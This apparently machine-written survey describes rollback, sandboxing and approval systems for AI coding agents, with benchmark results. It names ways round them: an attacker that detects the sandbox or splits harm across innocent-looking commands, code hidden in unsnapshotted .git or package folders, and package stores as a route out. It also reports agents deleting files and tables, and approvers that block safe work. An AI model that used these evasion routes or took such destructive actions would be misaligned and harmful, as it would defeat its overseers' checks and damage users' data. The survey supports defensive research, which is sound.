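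Software engineers call the second action a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in AI agents to "sagas", a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A system called SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and, if the task fails, runs these actions from last to first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a script creates a customer record and then attaches an order to it, the system has to remove the order before the record.

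An agent cannot truly undo many of its effects on outside systems because it does not control those systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback. It also warns that an agent may repeat an action after a restart, for example by paying the same bill twice.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar sorting into the software that runs an agent's tools. If the task succeeds, Atomix releases the effects it has held back, including the irreversible ones. If the task fails, it discards those effects and tries to compensate for any reversible changes it has already made to outside systems. This works only if someone has classified each tool correctly. For example, a tool that "updates an order" may also send the customer an automatic email, which can't be unsent.

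### Why nobody can undo the reading of a secret

Suppose the script also prints the shop's payment key. Printing it changes no file, so restoring the files doesn't undo the leak. The key is now in the text that the language model works from, and may also be on the servers of the company that runs the model. The shop can replace the key, but reversing a payment that someone has already made with it is harder than restoring a file. If the script prints private letters or medical records, the shop can't replace them as it can a key.

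*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent change files provisionally, but can pause a program when it tries to read a sensitive file and ask the user for permission. The rule applies to the file, so it works whichever command tries to read it.

A program can read secret information some time before that information leaks. If a script reads a key inside a sandbox with no network connection, and the system withholds the script's output from the agent, the system can still prevent a leak by deleting the sandbox and everything in it.

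Zhong and colleagues also conducted the review of 290 misuse reports that Rashidi cites. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower in everyday use.

### How CAPER approves a command after running it

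CAPER, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe, checks every shell command that a coding agent proposes:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network off, records the system calls and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report also shows what changed.
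4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and this report, and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the approver allows it, CAPER keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

As with Tether, an allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges the same run whose effects CAPER keeps.

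Examining a command's effects often reveals what its text does not. Each project defines `make clean` in its own file, so the same command deletes a folder of temporary build files in one project and the source code and its history in another. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

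Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 development tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks is paired with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
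|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks. Without an effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When the approver was given another model's prediction of the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below CAPER's 7.8%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Observing real effects instead of predicting them therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

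CAPER's false-alarm rate may be higher than 1.0% on other work. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% of tasks ended in harm when nothing was blocked. Many of these blocks were probably unnecessary. The share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, and the agent refused or stopped to ask the user more often.

The snapshot, recording and other sandbox work add about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver takes a median of another 3.2 seconds, so ten allowed commands would take roughly 37 seconds longer. The average cost of a SABER task rose from $0.006 to $0.019.

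All the YoloFS-Ext tasks come from 13 small projects, and the hidden harm is always a deleted or overwritten file. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. Such an attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox, spread the harm over several innocent-looking commands, or plant a program that does nothing until later. Each system attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much performance varies between runs.

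### Cordon and harm spread over several steps

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) postpones the decision until the end of a task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service failure reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key.

Cordon groups all these steps into one transaction, which it accepts or cancels as a whole. It writes file changes to a separate copy and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce others, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word. At the end, it checks the whole task against its rules and asks for approval where necessary. It then either applies the file changes and releases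 the messages, or cancels both.

For the shop's script, Cordon would keep the price changes in the copy and the email in the outbox, so the customer would never receive the email if the verdict is no. Cordon could also treat the database change as an outside effect and hold it back.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a similar unit, which becomes final only if the run meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the system restores the earlier state or compensates for the changes.

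The outbox also has to survive a crash. If the computer fails just after sending the email, a simple restart might send it again. Cordon gives each outside effect a unique key and retries it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Once an effect has been released, Cordon can only record it and help compensate for it.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks they had built. Without a defence, all 45 caused the harmful effect. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks cover five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents performed about as well with Cordon as without it.

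On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky actions, because many tasks ended early.

In another test, a script deliberately damaged a project and Cordon had to restore it. The rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore commands in Git, a version-control program, left newly created files behind. Even with an extra clean-up step, work could continue in only 12 of the 15 trials because Git did not restore some file permissions.

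Cordon's guarantee covers only tools whose effects it can observe. To save time, its snapshots also leave out some folders, including `.git` and one that holds installed packages. An agent can hide code in either folder, so Cordon may miss some attacks that take effect later.

### Fast rollback needs a good reason to roll back

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents a simpler transactional sandbox. The sandbox runs harmless commands directly and blocks commands on a denylist. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command fails.

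Yan's sandbox treats a command as failed only if it reports an error. The folder script would report success after deleting the wrong pictures, so the sandbox would discard the copy and make the loss permanent. The sandbox protects against half-finished installations much better than against programs that do the wrong thing without reporting an error.

Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. But the published times are 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time goes into copying the 250-megabyte project. At the same speed, copying a 10-gigabyte project would take more than a minute before every such command. The safety test had only ten scenarios, and the agent used a language model with only about 26 million parameters.

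*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the files and the running program without copying everything. It freezes the current files and records later changes in a new layer on top, so it can return to the earlier state by switching layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, which shares memory with the active one until either changes something. It needs both parts because, if it restored only the files, the program could continue with information in its memory that no longer matches them.

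A DeltaBox snapshot takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no noticeable delay, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the language model's next reply. Restoring a snapshot takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, a sandbox service that Dong and colleagues ran on their own hardware, needed 1,072 milliseconds for a snapshot and 425 to restore one.

These systems restore state at very different speeds, but they also use different grounds for doing so:

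| System | Size of each unit | What triggers a rollback | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPER | One command | A language model rejects the effects | SABER and YoloFS-Ext |
| Cordon | A whole task | The task breaks a rule, or the approver rejects it | 45 risky tasks, 5 damaged projects and 2 public benchmarks |
| Yan's sandbox | One command | The command reports an error | 10 scenarios in one project |
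| DeltaBox | One step of a search | The agent wants to try another solution | Searches for software fixes, and model training |

Dong and colleagues tested how quickly agents could try out different solutions, not whether DeltaBox prevented harm. The two goals may be compatible, since CAPER could use DeltaBox's snapshots. This would cut the delay for an allowed command only from about 3.7 to 3.4 seconds, because the approver takes most of that time.

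Rashidi notes that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Wu and colleagues are a partial exception. Nobody has run all four systems in the table on the same tasks, so readers cannot tell from the systems' success rates which is safest.

### When a program needs an answer from outside

Holding back an effect can change what the program does next. An email can wait in an outbox because the script doesn't need a reply. But suppose the shop's script orders a replacement from a supplier and puts the supplier's order number in the email. If the system holds back the order, the script has no order number to put in the email.

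The system could supply an invented order number, using a proxy that answers network requests with placeholders, as Wu and colleagues propose. The approver could then examine the rest of the script, but the email would contain the false number. The system would have to run that part again after placing the real order, and the approver would have judged only the earlier run.

The system can also hold the order until it has checked the script so far, as Tether does. This makes the check lazy at that point, and the approver has to decide without seeing the later steps. Some services could help by offering a "dry run", which shows what a request would do without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues recommend this for services that agents use.

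With the network off, a script that needs a missing package fails, although it might work in normal use. Wu and colleagues argue that a system can safely allow downloads from package stores because the downloaded files stay in the container. But the Hugging Face attack showed that a package store can also become a route out of a sandbox.

### Other people may use a provisional change

Suppose the script changes the order to "refunded" at 10:00, and the shop's accounting program reads the change and pays the customer at 10:01. If the approver rejects the script at 10:02, changing the row back to "paid" does not return the money. A compensating action in the database is no longer enough, because the change has already had an effect outside it.

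An open transaction prevents this by hiding the new value, but anyone else who wants to change the same row may have to wait. A 3.2-second wait for an automatic approver is often acceptable, but if a person takes 20 minutes to respond, customers may be unable to change their orders in the meantime.

Restoring files can also erase someone else's work. If a colleague edits one of the price files during the check, restoring an old snapshot of the whole folder removes that edit. To avoid this, the system has to restore only what the script changed. Accepting the script's version could also remove the colleague's edit, because the script started from an older copy. A system can prevent this by comparing the real file with that older copy before it accepts the change.

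When several agents are running, a system also needs to check whether earlier actions could still interfere. Atomix delays the final step until no earlier, conflicting action on the same resource can still arrive.

### Approvers get tired

Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Wu and colleagues. Most of those requests may be harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 misuse reports, the user had contributed to the problem by letting the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a good decision.

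Provisional changes reduce the number of questions a user must answer, because the user can review the combined result at the end instead of every command. In a test with 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS required 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and agents completed almost all the tasks with either system. Real projects could produce hundreds of changed files, and a tired user may approve a long list as quickly as a single command.

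YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed, so it can undo its own mistakes. In the first test, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In one of the other three, it noticed that a script had deleted the source code but took this for a normal part of the job. The changes remained provisional, so the user could reject them.

Wu and colleagues found weaker results on YoloFS-Ext. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the 102 ended in harm. They take this as evidence that someone other than the agent should judge the effects. But their version of YoloFS had no permission requests and no final human review, so the harm rate measures only how well the agent corrected itself.

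An automatic approver isn't subject to fatigue, but it must be capable enough to interpret the report correctly. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model in CAPER's role, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, even though the model received the same kind of evidence.
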